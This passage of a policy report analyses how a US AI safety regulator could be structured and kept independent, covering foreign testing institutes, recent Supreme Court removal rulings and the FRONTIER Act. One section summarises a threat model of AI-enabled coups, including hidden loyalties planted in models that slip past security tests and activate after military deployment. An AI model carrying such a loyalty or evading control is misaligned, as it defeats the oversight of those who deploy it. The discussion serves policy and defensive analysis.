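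Germany is still deciding how to set up its institute. Its National Security Council agreed in June 2026 to create one, which began as a "virtual" body drawing on staff from the cybersecurity office and the Federal Network Agency, a civilian regulator. The industry association Bitkom favours a structure close to the British model. Its *AI Security Institute* (2026) calls for the digital ministry to lead, with the interior and defence ministries involved, and for a law that would eventually give the institute access to classified material.

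*Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) proposes making the institute a company wholly owned by the state, which could pay more than the civil service and perhaps carry money over from one year to the next. The government would still appoint the director and could issue instructions, so the proposal would solve a hiring problem but leave the institute's formal independence largely unchanged.

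#### Access to models

Britain has had better access to models than France, but its access has not been steady, which counts against the view that placement matters much. The British institute received a preview of Mythos in April 2026 and tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to any organisation outside the United States. Later that month the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back new models from the British until American officials had tested them. A senior American official explained that "they're American companies". ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director.

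The British institute kept the same home and ties throughout. In October it regained access after its minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied for it. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* treats the change as a reversal by Washington. Narayan did not call it permanent, and The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes the minister on the need to be "clear-eyed" when relying on someone else's technology.

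The European Union's cybersecurity agency is also civilian. It already had OpenAI's most advanced models, but the EU negotiated from June until September before the agency got Anthropic's Mythos 5 (Boursorama's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos*). The agency's civilian status can't explain the difference between the two companies.

French access looks more limited. LeMagIT wrote in February 2026 that the public generally had to take developers' word on the gravest risks. In November the head of Inria, Bruno Sportisse, said evaluation would remain a utopia if developers refused to share certain information, such as a model's numerical weights. In Alliancy's *Bruno Sportisse : "L'Inria doit faire de la recherche de très haut niveau*, he proposed building scientific credibility and developing French tests that developers would find worth discussing, but did not mention the security secretariat.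 INESIA is also newer than the British institute, which NDTV Profit describes as the best-funded government tester of leading models, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from INESIA's placement.

The German debate suggests that developers may fear enforcement more than military involvement. Pralle and colleagues worry that the Federal Network Agency could use what a company volunteers to the institute as grounds for asking the European Commission to act against that company. They recommend sharing only general findings with regulators. This is a problem for supporters of the Authority, which would itself be a regulator, because moving testers out of the Pentagon won't help if companies withhold models from any testers who can punish them.

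A legal power to demand models would solve that problem, and voluntary access has drawbacks of its own. Wählisch points out that an institute that criticises a developer too forcefully may lose access to the next model. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth" (The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). But a company forced to hand over a model may still be slow to explain how it works.

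Housing AI testing in a security body has not deterred foreign governments from cooperating. Officials from France's defence secretariat took part in the Bonn meeting in July 2026 where France and Germany agreed to cooperate on evaluating advanced models (Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA*). The damage to cooperation has come from the American side. The administration barred all foreign nationals from Mythos for most of June on national-security grounds, and the September request shut out one of its closest allies. An American testing body inside the defence establishment might be no less trusted abroad, but it would probably find it easier to exclude foreign partners.

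#### Publication of results

Where a government places its AI institute has had little visible effect on publication so far. The British institute kept publishing after its name and partners changed in 2025. INESIA, which sits under a defence secretariat, has published its plans and intends to release an open-source library for testing detectors of AI-generated content. These examples are weak evidence of whether either institute would publish findings that embarrassed its government. The clearest case of suppression in 2026 involved CAISI, and the pressure came from the administration it belonged to.

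### Delay and the race with China

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. People who see AI as a race of this kind think that time spent on safety review helps a rival, and that review by both an independent regulator and the defence establishment would take longer than review by one body.

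How much time a second body adds depends on whether it works alongside the first or after it. Belfield thought in 2024 that regulating training runs would be a light burden, because only a few companies could carry out the largest ones, and only once or twice a year. The pace has since picked up. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. Some new versions may be refinements that need less scrutiny, but a regulator that took three months over every release would fall behind. The British institute tested GPT-6 Astra in time for its launch, so outside testing can fit a launch schedule. But the institute had no power to delay the launch, and testers who have that power may want to be more certain before they approve a release.

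A slower public release also need not slow the armed forces, because the June order already provides for the government to get models early. The armed forces would be delayed only if the Authority could also hold up military use, and Congress would decide separately whether to give it that power.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the race with China is a reason not to lower safety thresholds. Military AI adopted in haste would have weaknesses that China could exploit, so lower thresholds could make the United States lose the lead they are supposed to protect. In April 2025 they could also point to AI's poor performance, but that part of their case is out of date now that a model can break into sensitive government systems within hours. Their concern about security still stands, because a very capable agent that ignores its limits is a liability inside a military network.

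The size of the American lead and the length of a review can be measured, but how much danger to accept for the sake of a lead is a value judgement. On that question, concern about delay conflicts with concern about the defence establishment judging its own tools. Hastings-Woodhouse agrees that autocracies must not win global dominance through AI, but wants the project's leaders to be able to abandon the race if evidence emerges against continuing. Evaluators would find it hard to give such evidence to superiors who are running the race.

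### One commander for the AI and its review

The last premise concerns power more than accuracy. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, begins by noting that anyone who wants to seize a state has long needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep the government running. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. AI that could do their jobs would remove the need for their cooperation.

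The three describe several ways this could happen. Military or political leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal to them alone. Someone at a developer could build a hidden loyalty into a system that security tests fail to detect and that affects its behaviour only after the military has started using it. Or a few senior people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design, persuasion and planning until they were strong enough to take over.

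Safety evaluators can look for hidden loyalties in an AI model, test whether it follows unlawful orders, and notice when one office is using a system nobody else may examine. But if they report to the person who would gain from these problems, their warnings go to someone with a reason to ignore them. Davidson and colleagues recommend audits for secret loyalties, rules for the government's own use of AI, and several independent suppliers for critical systems. A regulator outside the chain of command could enforce such rules, and so, to some extent, could Congress, inspectors general and the courts.

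Hastings-Woodhouse's design for an AGI project shows what such a check might look like. Congress would create a civilian-led board of technical experts, and the project would need the board's approval to train a much larger model or to use one internally for specified kinds of research. The most consequential decisions would need a supermajority. One precedent is the Interim Committee of 1945, which advised on nuclear energy during the war. Its four scientific advisers were not full members and could only recommend, so Hastings-Woodhouse would give the experts binding votes. But Hastings-Woodhouse wants civilians in charge because AGI would have uses far beyond the military, and leaves the risk of concentrated power largely outside the paper's scope, so the design does little to support the argument about coups.

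Some steps in that argument are better supported than others. History supports the claim that coups need many people to take part. The claim that AI could replace enough of those people is a forecast. It is furthest from present reality for soldiers and closest for the hacking, planning and paperwork that AI agents already do. A President can already take control of one safety reviewer, CAISSI.

The opposing argument is that elected officials should control the armed forces. Voters chose the President but not the Authority's commissioners, who would hold considerable unelected power if they could switch off systems the military depends on. Khlaaf and Myers West report that Starr went further, arguing that technical experts in a democracy should only measure risk, and that experts also deciding how much risk the public must bear is a sign of autocracy.

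Supporters of separation can partly answer this by noting that elected control includes Congress, which would write the Authority's statute, set its budget and confirm its heads. The Authority would also be poorly equipped to seize power, because it could refuse permission but not order anyone to act. It could still obstruct a legitimate defence, or fall under the influence of the companies it regulates.

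Starr's objection is a reason to narrow the Authority's job. Congress could decide how much risk is acceptable and leave the Authority to determine whether a model exceeds it. Hastings-Woodhouse would likewise confine the board to technical safety rather than strategy, but admits there is no clear line between them. Fear of falling behind a rival can change how much risk seems tolerable, even to a board that has no say over strategy.

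A President determined to misuse military AI might ignore the Authority or dismiss its heads, but Congress, the courts and the officers receiving the orders would at least be able to see it happen.

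## Which forms of independence remain lawful

The President could probably dismiss the heads of the Authority lawfully. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (29 June 2026), the Supreme Court struck down removal protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices mergers and unfair business practices, and overruled the 1935 precedent that had protected most other commissions. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, it kept removal protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve. Congress can still give a regulator some independence, but the more power it gives the regulator over companies, the less it can protect the regulator's heads from dismissal.

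### Trump v. Slaughter

President Trump first nominated Rebecca Slaughter, a Democrat, to the FTC in 2018. The FTC's statute has the usual clause limiting removal to listed causes, but in March 2025 Trump dismissed Slaughter and the only other Democratic commissioner, Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of those causes. The stated reason was that their service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and a district court ordered the government to let her keep working. The Supreme Court suspended that order, took the case before the appeals court had decided it, and ruled against her six to three.

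Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, started from Article II of the Constitution, which vests "the executive Power" in one President, who must take care that the laws are faithfully executed. No President can do that alone, so officials do most of the work, using power that belongs to the President. Voters can hold the President responsible for what these officials do only if the President can dismiss them. Roberts concluded that dismissing them at will is part of the executive power, and that Congress cannot restrict it, just as it cannot restrict pardons.

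The Constitution mentions removal from office only in connection with impeachment, so much of the argument is about history. When the First Congress created the Department of Foreign Affairs in 1789, the House deleted words saying that the President could remove its Secretary, because they could be read as Congress granting him that power. The majority treats this "Decision of 1789" as having settled the question. It also relies on *Myers v. United States* (1926), which upheld President Wilson's dismissal of a postmaster without the Senate's consent.

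The main obstacle was *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. In 1933 President Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner who obstructed the New Deal. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for back pay. In 1935 a unanimous Court ruled against Roosevelt. It reasoned that the FTC exercised no executive power because it assisted Congress by investigating and reporting, and assisted the courts by recommending remedies. Congress later created dozens of bodies with the same protection from dismissal.

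The Court had been weakening that reasoning for decades. In 1988 it acknowledged that the FTC's powers would by then count as executive, at least to some degree. In 2010 and 2020 it refused to extend *Humphrey's Executor* to new kinds of agency, and in 2026 it overruled what remained of it. Roberts added a practical argument that agencies independent of the President tend to become more subservient to Congress. He supported it with a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now a justice, who dissented.

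#### The test

After *Slaughter*, whether a body can lawfully be independent of the President depends on what it does, not on what Congress calls it or how many members it has. A body that enforces a law against private parties exercises executive power, so the President must be able to dismiss its heads. The Court found that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes rules with the force of law, when it investigates companies and enforces the rules through its own hearings, and when it sues on behalf of the United States.

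An Authority that licensed frontier models or fined their developers would clearly meet this test. One that only told developers which safety results to file would probably meet it too, since one of the rules the Court listed as executive specifies which documents a company must submit before it buys another.

Under the opinion, a body that exercises no executive power need not be under the President's control, and Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work. Roberts cited *Buckley v. Valeo*, a 1976 case about the Federal Election Commission, which contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". The latter can count as help to Congress. The Court did not decide whether Congress may protect the judges of specialised courts such as the Tax Court, or whether some functions traditionally performed outside the executive branch are exempt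 from the general rule. Justice Thomas did not join this part of the opinion.

Independence therefore looks legally safe when a regulator investigates what AI models can do so that Congress can legislate, but not when it investigates in order to punish a developer. Compulsory testing could fit either description, and the opinion gives little help in deciding which applies.

The ruling itself covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes similar clauses at dozens of other agencies as legally precarious. By then Trump had dismissed dozens of officials covered by such clauses, and members of at least eight agencies had sued.

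#### What happens to the powers

When a court strikes down an official's protection from removal, it must decide whether the rest of the statute can stand without it, a question called severability. The majority noted in a footnote that in past cases the Court had removed only that protection and left the agency's powers intact. It said the dissenters were free to argue for a different approach in a case that raised the issue. Congress might grant the Authority strong powers because it expects protected commissioners to use them, and a court could then remove the protection and leave those powers with people the President controls. To guard against this, drafters could add a fallback clause under which the most dangerous powers lapse if the protection is struck down.

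Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried about this transfer. Independent agencies also write rules and judge disputes, and Gorsuch doubted that Congress would have given them so much power had it known that the President would come to control it. A business out of favour with the White House might defeat one agency's investigation and then face a new rule from a second agency and a hearing before a third. Congress can delegate such powers by a simple majority, but taking them back over the veto of a President who wants to keep them requires two-thirds of both houses.

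In his concurrence, Gorsuch proposes that courts enforce limits they already recognise. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not delegate its power to make laws. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency claiming an extraordinary power must point to clear words in a statute. No other justice joined the concurrence, but an AI regulator would be an obvious place to apply its reasoning. A statute that required the Authority to keep AI "reasonably safe" would invite a challenge. It would be easier to defend if it listed the dangerous capabilities and specified what must follow from each.

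#### The dissent

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, argued that *Humphrey's Executor* should have decided the case. Congress had protected commissioners from removal since it created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887, and over a dozen Presidents had accepted this. The two sides also disagree about what Congress decided in 1789. Sotomayor read the debate that year as being about whether the President had any removal power, which would leave Congress free to limit it. Roberts replied that if the power comes from the Constitution, no statute can limit it.

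The dissent's practical point, that other protections depend on protection from dismissal, is more useful for designing a regulator. A President can defeat a party-balance rule by dismissing everyone from the other party, as happened at the FTC, where only two commissioners were left when the Court ruled. A President could even dismiss everyone except the chair. Sotomayor named the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the bodies that would probably come under the President's control.

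### The Federal Reserve exception

In August 2025 the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency accused Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, of mortgage fraud. Trump called for her resignation on social media, and on 25 August sent a letter dismissing her. No President had tried to dismiss a governor in the central bank's 111 years. A district court blocked the dismissal, and the Supreme Court left that order in place by five votes to four. It held that the statute entitles a governor to an explanation of the evidence and a chance to answer it before being dismissed. It also set a fairly high bar for "cause", so that a President can't use a minor misstep as a pretext to install someone they prefer. Trump may still try again after giving Cook a hearing.

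The government had not disputed that Congress may protect the Federal Reserve's governors, but the majority addressed the question in reply to a dissent by Justice Thomas and upheld the protection on historical grounds. The First Congress chartered a national bank in 1791 and put it under directors who answered to private stockholders. Alexander Hamilton, who proposed the bank, feared that even a suspicion of political manipulation would ruin its credit. The Court saw the Federal Reserve as the modern successor to that arrangement.

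Justice Barrett objected in dissent that this issue was outside the case and that the answer was in "serious tension" with *Slaughter*. Only Roberts and Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases. An exception for the Authority would need the votes of the three *Slaughter* dissenters and at least two other justices. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the Court may look for a Founding-era precedent before it accepts another exception, but AI safety has no obvious precedent from the 1790s.

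Putting the Authority inside the Federal Reserve might not bring it within the Federal Reserve's exception. The Court said in a footnote that it did "not suggest that Congress could" give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers only remotely connected with monetary policy. This is a warning rather than a ban, since no such law was before the Court. Congress might be able to have the Federal Reserve supervise how banks use AI, but licensing frontier models would be much harder to connect with monetary policy.

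Placing the regulator inside the Federal Reserve System would not be enough to protect its head from dismissal at will either. Congress put the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau there, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Seila Law* (2020) that the President could dismiss the bureau's director at will.

### White House review of commissions

A President can also steer a commission without dismissing anyone. Executive Order 14215, which Trump signed in February 2025, requires independent agencies to send their significant rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the part of the President's budget office that already reviewed other agencies' rules. Under the order, the budget director must also adjust these agencies' spending, within the law, to suit the President's priorities. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but covers its bank supervision, the side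 of the Federal Reserve where an AI regulator would most likely sit.

Another clause in the order forbids officials from advancing an interpretation of the law that contradicts the President's or the Attorney General's. If the Authority's lawyers concluded that a new model met the statutory definition of a frontier model and the Attorney General disagreed, the order would require the Authority to accept the Attorney General's view.

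Commissioners who defied the order in 2025 could have argued that disobedience was not a lawful cause for dismissal. Since *Slaughter*, they can no longer argue this. Congress could still by statute exempt the Authority from review, letting it publish a rule without anyone's clearance, but the people who signed the rule would know that they might be dismissed for it.

### Forms the Authority could take

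The table shows how the two rulings affect the main options. "Giving up" a power means that the form would be unlawful, or at serious risk in court, if Congress included that power.

| Form | Who could dismiss its head | Power it would have to give up |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory commission | The President, at will | None |
| Office inside Commerce | The Commerce Secretary or the President | None, if the head is removable at will |
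| Cabinet department | The President, at will | None |
| Unit of the Federal Reserve | Probably the President | Powers remote from monetary policy |
| Advisory board | The President, unless courts recognise an exception | Binding rules, penalties and lawsuits |
| Body in the legislative branch | Congress, or an official of that branch | Binding rules, penalties and lawsuits |
| Self-regulatory organisation | Its own board | The final say on rules and penalties |

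A commission whose members the President can dismiss can still hold any power Congress gives it. It is also slightly more independent than a department, because several people have to vote, their terms end in different years, and the President needs the Senate to confirm their replacements. A President who wants a different decision may have to dismiss someone publicly to get it. The FTC and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission show that a determined President will do this, but most Presidents before 2025 did not.

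The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has no removal clause, but Gorsuch notes in his concurrence that this had generally not prevented it from being independent until now. Custom can therefore keep a commission independent in practice with little legal protection, for as long as Presidents think it improper to interfere. A new regulator would have no such custom to rely on.

A cabinet department is not independent of the president. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Its secretary would sit in the Cabinet with the Secretary of Defense, which could help in a dispute with the Pentagon, but the president could dismiss both secretaries. Since *Slaughter*, choosing a department over a commission means giving up little formal independence,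 much less than before.

An office inside the Commerce Department seems even less independent because the Secretary could overrule it, but its lower rank might allow stronger protection from dismissal. In 1886 the Supreme Court let Congress restrict the dismissal of an "inferior officer", an official who works under a superior and whom a department head may appoint. In 1988 it upheld similar protection for an independent prosecutor. Congress could try to use these precedents by having the Commerce Secretary appoint a chief evaluator of AI models who could be dismissed only for cause.

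Relying on the inferior-officer exception to protect an evaluator from dismissal by the President would be risky. The Congressional Research Service notes that even before *Slaughter* the Court had described the exception narrowly, as covering inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking authority. The evaluator could run tests and report results, but someone else would have to make the rules. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, thinks the decision makes room for arguments that the President may dismiss such officers too. According to the dissent, the government did not deny at the hearing that its reasoning extends to them. A Secretary could also keep the evaluator but ignore the reports.

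### Whether an advisory board is any safer

If only bodies without executive power can keep their protection, Congress could make the Authority purely advisory. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is a good test because its job is to watch the defence establishment. It reviews counterterrorism programmes, including the NSA's, for their effects on privacy and civil liberties. It can read agencies' classified records and publish recommendations, but it cannot order an agency to do anything. It has still had real influence. In 2014 it concluded that the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records had no sound basis in law, and Congress ended the programme the following year.

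In January 2025 the administration dismissed the board's three Democratic members, leaving one member out of five, too few for a quorum. Two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) declared their dismissals unlawful and void, and ruled that the President could remove LeBlanc before the end of his term only for cause.

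The government appealed. *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025) records that the appeals court put the case on hold when the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Slaughter*. The appeals judges heard the case in November 2026 and do not seem to have ruled yet.

One of the two questions before the judges is whether Congress protected the board's members at all, because the board's statute has no removal clause. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*, reports that LeBlanc and Felten's lawyer argued from the statute's history. Congress originally put the board inside the Executive Office of the President. It later moved the board out and deleted a clause saying that members served at the President's pleasure. The lawyer took these changes as a sign that Congress wanted the board to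 be independent. Members of Congress (2025) filed a brief on the same side.

The other question is whether the Constitution allows such protection after *Slaughter*. The board makes no rules for private companies and punishes nobody, which helps its case. But it belongs to the executive branch and advises the President as well as reporting to Congress. The Court said that Congress may create independent agencies to assist with its own functions, but may not "foist those agencies upon the President". The government can argue that this phrase describes an adviser inside the executive branch. James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, warns that the outcome could affect other agencies.

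Even a win would come too late for Felten, because his term ended in January 2025 and, under the district court's order, he could stay for at most a year after that. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028. So far the advisory form has given the members a credible legal case, but it did not stop the President from creating the vacancies immediately.

Congress could improve on the board's statute by writing an advisory Authority's removal protection explicitly, which would settle the argument about what Congress intended. It could also let the Authority's staff keep testing models and publishing the results when the Authority lacks a quorum, so that a President would gain less by emptying the seats. That change would be useful even if the courts struck down the removal protection.

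### Outside the executive branch

Congress has its own agencies, and the President has much less control over them. The best known is the Government Accountability Office. The President appoints its head, the Comptroller General, to a 15-year term, but only Congress can remove them before the term ends.

In 1986 the Supreme Court limited the work that an official with that independence may do. A law to shrink the budget deficit had let the Comptroller General decide how much to cut from federal programmes and required the President to carry out the cuts. In *Bowsher v. Synar* the Court struck down this arrangement because deciding what a law requires and then carrying it out is executive work, which Congress may not give to someone it can remove.

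An Authority of this form could test AI models that developers chose to submit, examine how federal agencies use AI, and publish what it found. It could not order a developer to hold back a dangerous model. Congress would have to pass a law to act on its warnings, which is slow, though committees could subpoena documents from companies in the meantime. This form offers the most protection from the President, but the Authority would still depend on Congress for money, and a majority that found its reports inconvenient could cut its funding.

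The boundary of the legislative branch is also in dispute. In 2025 the administration dismissed Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, whose office is part of the Library of Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court let her stay in office while her lawsuit continues but said that this was not a ruling on the merits. The Copyright Office issues regulations, which makes it easier to argue that it does executive work. An Authority that only tested and reported would have a stronger claim to belong to the legislative branch.

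#### A private regulator

Congress could also leave much of the regulating to a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that an industry funds and a federal agency supervises. The usual model is FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Reports of a plan for a similar AI body emerged in July 2026. Such a body can pay market salaries and could keep working through a federal hiring freeze or a late appropriation.

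The President cannot dismiss FINRA's chief executive, whom its board appoints. But FINRA needs the SEC's approval for its rules, and the SEC can overturn its penalties. Since the President can now dismiss the SEC's members, the White House can influence FINRA indirectly. An AI regulator modelled on FINRA would have the same weakness under any federal supervisor.

Loosening the supervision would run into a different rule, which lets a private body help regulate an industry only if a government agency keeps the final say. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm from the industry before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Making the body more official doesn't solve the problem either. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors and allowed the SEC to remove its members only for cause. The Supreme Court struck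 down that protection in 2010 because the President could control the board only through SEC commissioners, who the Court assumed were also removable only for cause.

FINRA's design also does not make a regulator any more independent of industry. FINRA has thousands of brokerage firms as members, so it depends little on any one of them, but an AI version would depend on as few companies as a regulator funded by AI companies' fees.

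### Protections that survive

Congress can still enact several protections that don't depend on removal clauses. Most of them slow interference or make it more visible, and each has a legal weakness.

#### Money

In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding, which comes from the Federal Reserve instead of yearly appropriations. The Court required only that a statute identify the money's source and purpose. The Authority could therefore have permanent funding from industry fees or another source.

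An agency with its own source of funding can still go without money if its director declines to request it. In February 2025 Russell Vought, who was running both the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the President's budget office, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would not take its next payment. The law let the bureau's director decide how much it needed, and the President had chosen him. A better statute would transfer a fixed sum to the Authority automatically and require the Authority to spend it on testing.

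#### Reports and procedures

Congress can require the Authority to send every evaluation to named committees within a set number of days. It can also set rules for how the Authority makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to make general procedural rules for agencies. The Service suggests quorum rules, or supermajority votes that would need the consent of at least one member from the minority party. Under such rules, the commission could not act if the President dismissed the minority members.

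Whether that would protect the public depends on what happens under the law when the Authority does nothing. If developers needed its approval to release a frontier model, a President who emptied the seats would halt every release, and the companies would soon complain. If they could release models unless the Authority objected, they would benefit from an empty commission because it could not object. Requiring a supermajority vote makes the second arrangement worse, because one or two members could then block any objection.

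Reporting duties also have weaknesses. Presidents have long claimed a right to keep classified or privileged information from Congress, and many of the most alarming test results would be classified. The Authority's head might also soften a report to avoid dismissal, and a deadline would not prevent that. Requiring the Authority to send Congress the evaluators' original findings along with the head's summary would make any softening easier to spot.

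#### Staff

Civil service law protects most federal employees from arbitrary dismissal, but it exempts jobs that involve making or advocating policy. Gorsuch pointed to a 2026 rule that added tens of thousands of positions to this exemption, including some at independent agencies. An evaluator who recommends delaying a model could easily be classified as exempt. Congress could prevent this by stating in the statute that technical evaluators do not make policy. *Slaughter* did not decide whether the Constitution allows any civil service protection for people who carry out the law, and the dissent raised this as a concern.

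Courts still enforce the procedures that exist. In July 2026 a federal appeals court ruled for intelligence officers whom the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had tried to dismiss because of temporary assignments to diversity programmes. Law & Crime's *4th Circuit lectures DOJ while ruling in favor of CIA agents* explains that the agencies had ignored their own regulations, which allowed the officers to seek reassignment and to appeal. The judges held that these rights apply even when the order to dismiss comes from the top. But the officers had no right to keep their jobs. An agency can also rewrite its own regulations, so the Authority's staff would be safer if the same procedures were in a statute.

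#### Detailed criteria and the courts

The President can replace the person who applies a statute but cannot change the statute. The more precisely Congress defines which models the Authority must test and which results must block a release, the less it matters who runs the Authority. Since 2024, courts have also interpreted statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading, so a head who does what the President wants could not easily exempt a dangerous model by reinterpreting the statute. Precise criteria would also help with Gorsuch's objections to open-ended delegation.

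AI changes faster than Congress legislates, so a threshold written for this year's models may miss next year's or catch harmless ones. Congress could let the Authority update the threshold, but that would return discretion to an official the President can dismiss. As a compromise, Congress could let the Authority tighten the criteria by ordinary rule but require an act of Congress to loosen them.

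Someone also has to sue the Authority when it breaks the law. Congress might create a specialised court for AI cases with judges protected from removal, since *Slaughter* left open whether such judges can keep that protection. Ordinary courts can already strike down a decision that has no reasoned basis and order an agency to take a specific step that a statute requires. They are much less willing to review a decision not to act against a company. Since 1985 they have presumed that such choices belong to the agency, and *Slaughter* repeated that the executive sets its own enforcement priorities. To overcome that presumption, Congress would have to impose firm duties on the Authority, such as testing every covered model within 60 days.

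Even then, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury, which is easy for a developer that has lost its licence but hard for people who fear a future accident. Without further changes to the law, court review would therefore protect companies from a strict Authority much better than it would protect everyone else from a passive one.

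## What the regulator would be empowered to do

The bills now in Congress would mostly give power over frontier models to existing departments, but the Authority would need the same powers. The most detailed is the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced in July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to run the system day to day, but would leave emergency decisions to the Commerce Secretary.

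The bill began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that the two released in June. They split the draft up because as many as eight committees could have claimed parts of it, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In late November, Obernolte still hoped to pass the summer's AI legislation before the new Congress meets on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

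Trahan has since outlined a stronger version. Her revisions of 19 November would create an Office of AI Security led by a Senate-confirmed official, have the government assign evaluators to developers, and add corrective orders. Her news release, carried by Targeted News Service, promised the bill text later, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that it had still not appeared a week afterwards. For now, only the July version has text that can be checked.

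### Which developers the law would cover

Under the FRONTIER Act, a frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The Act groups developers into tiers by size, and each tier adds duties to those of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Money test, over the past 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
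| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | Safety framework, registration, yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

To apply these tests, the government needs to know a company's computing use and finances, and it would learn the computing use mostly from the company. The money tests also leave a gap, because a laboratory that had spent $5 billion on a model but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier. It has to meet both tests to move up. The framework behind a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated avoids this problem. A developer of very large models would need to meet only one of two tests, annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic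 Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

A more serious weakness is that the Under Secretary could raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds but not lower them. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing, so a dangerous model could stay below 10^26 operations, and only Congress could then bring it under the law. It would be safer to let the Under Secretary lower the thresholds and leave raising them to Congress.

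### Safety standards

Large developers would write most of their own standards. Each would have to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it looks for dangerous capabilities, protects its models' weights (the trained numbers that determine what a model does), responds to incidents, and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set the frameworks' minimum requirements. But each company would choose its own risk thresholds, and one that promised little could comply easily.

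The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have provided weapons help that isn't publicly available, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Many small frauds would not count, even if their losses totalled more than $1 billion, unless they formed one incident.

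The very large developers would face a further test of whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. If that means comparing expected values, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 trillion disaster is an expected loss of $1 billion, and a developer that could plausibly forecast $2 billion in benefits would pass. Most of the people exposed to the disaster would have no part in the forecast. The test also leaves officials and auditors, not Congress, to decide how much danger the public should accept.

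OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework calls for evaluations of severe risks, comparable transparency reports, outside audits and a safety condition on government purchasing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that these requirements depend on evaluation methods that don't exist yet and would have to be developed first. The same problem would affect the FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadlines. NIST's guidance on measuring uplift is still a first draft, and the first binding standards would probably cover paperwork and procedure because officials know how to check those.

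The SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined on 19 November, takes a similar approach. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency, backed by civil penalties and emergency powers, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The sponsors are still taking advice on the text, so nobody can yet say how demanding its standards would be.

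### Registration and licensing

A registry shows the government who is building frontier models. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer could not develop, deploy or operate such a model without filing a yearly statement of its offices, main owners and contacts, and paying a fee. The fine for not filing would be $10,000 a day, which is little to a company of that size. The fees would cover only the cost of running the registry, so the rest of the Under Secretary's work would depend on yearly appropriations. The statement doesn't cover training plans, so the government could have an up-to-date list of developers and not know that one of them had started its largest training run.

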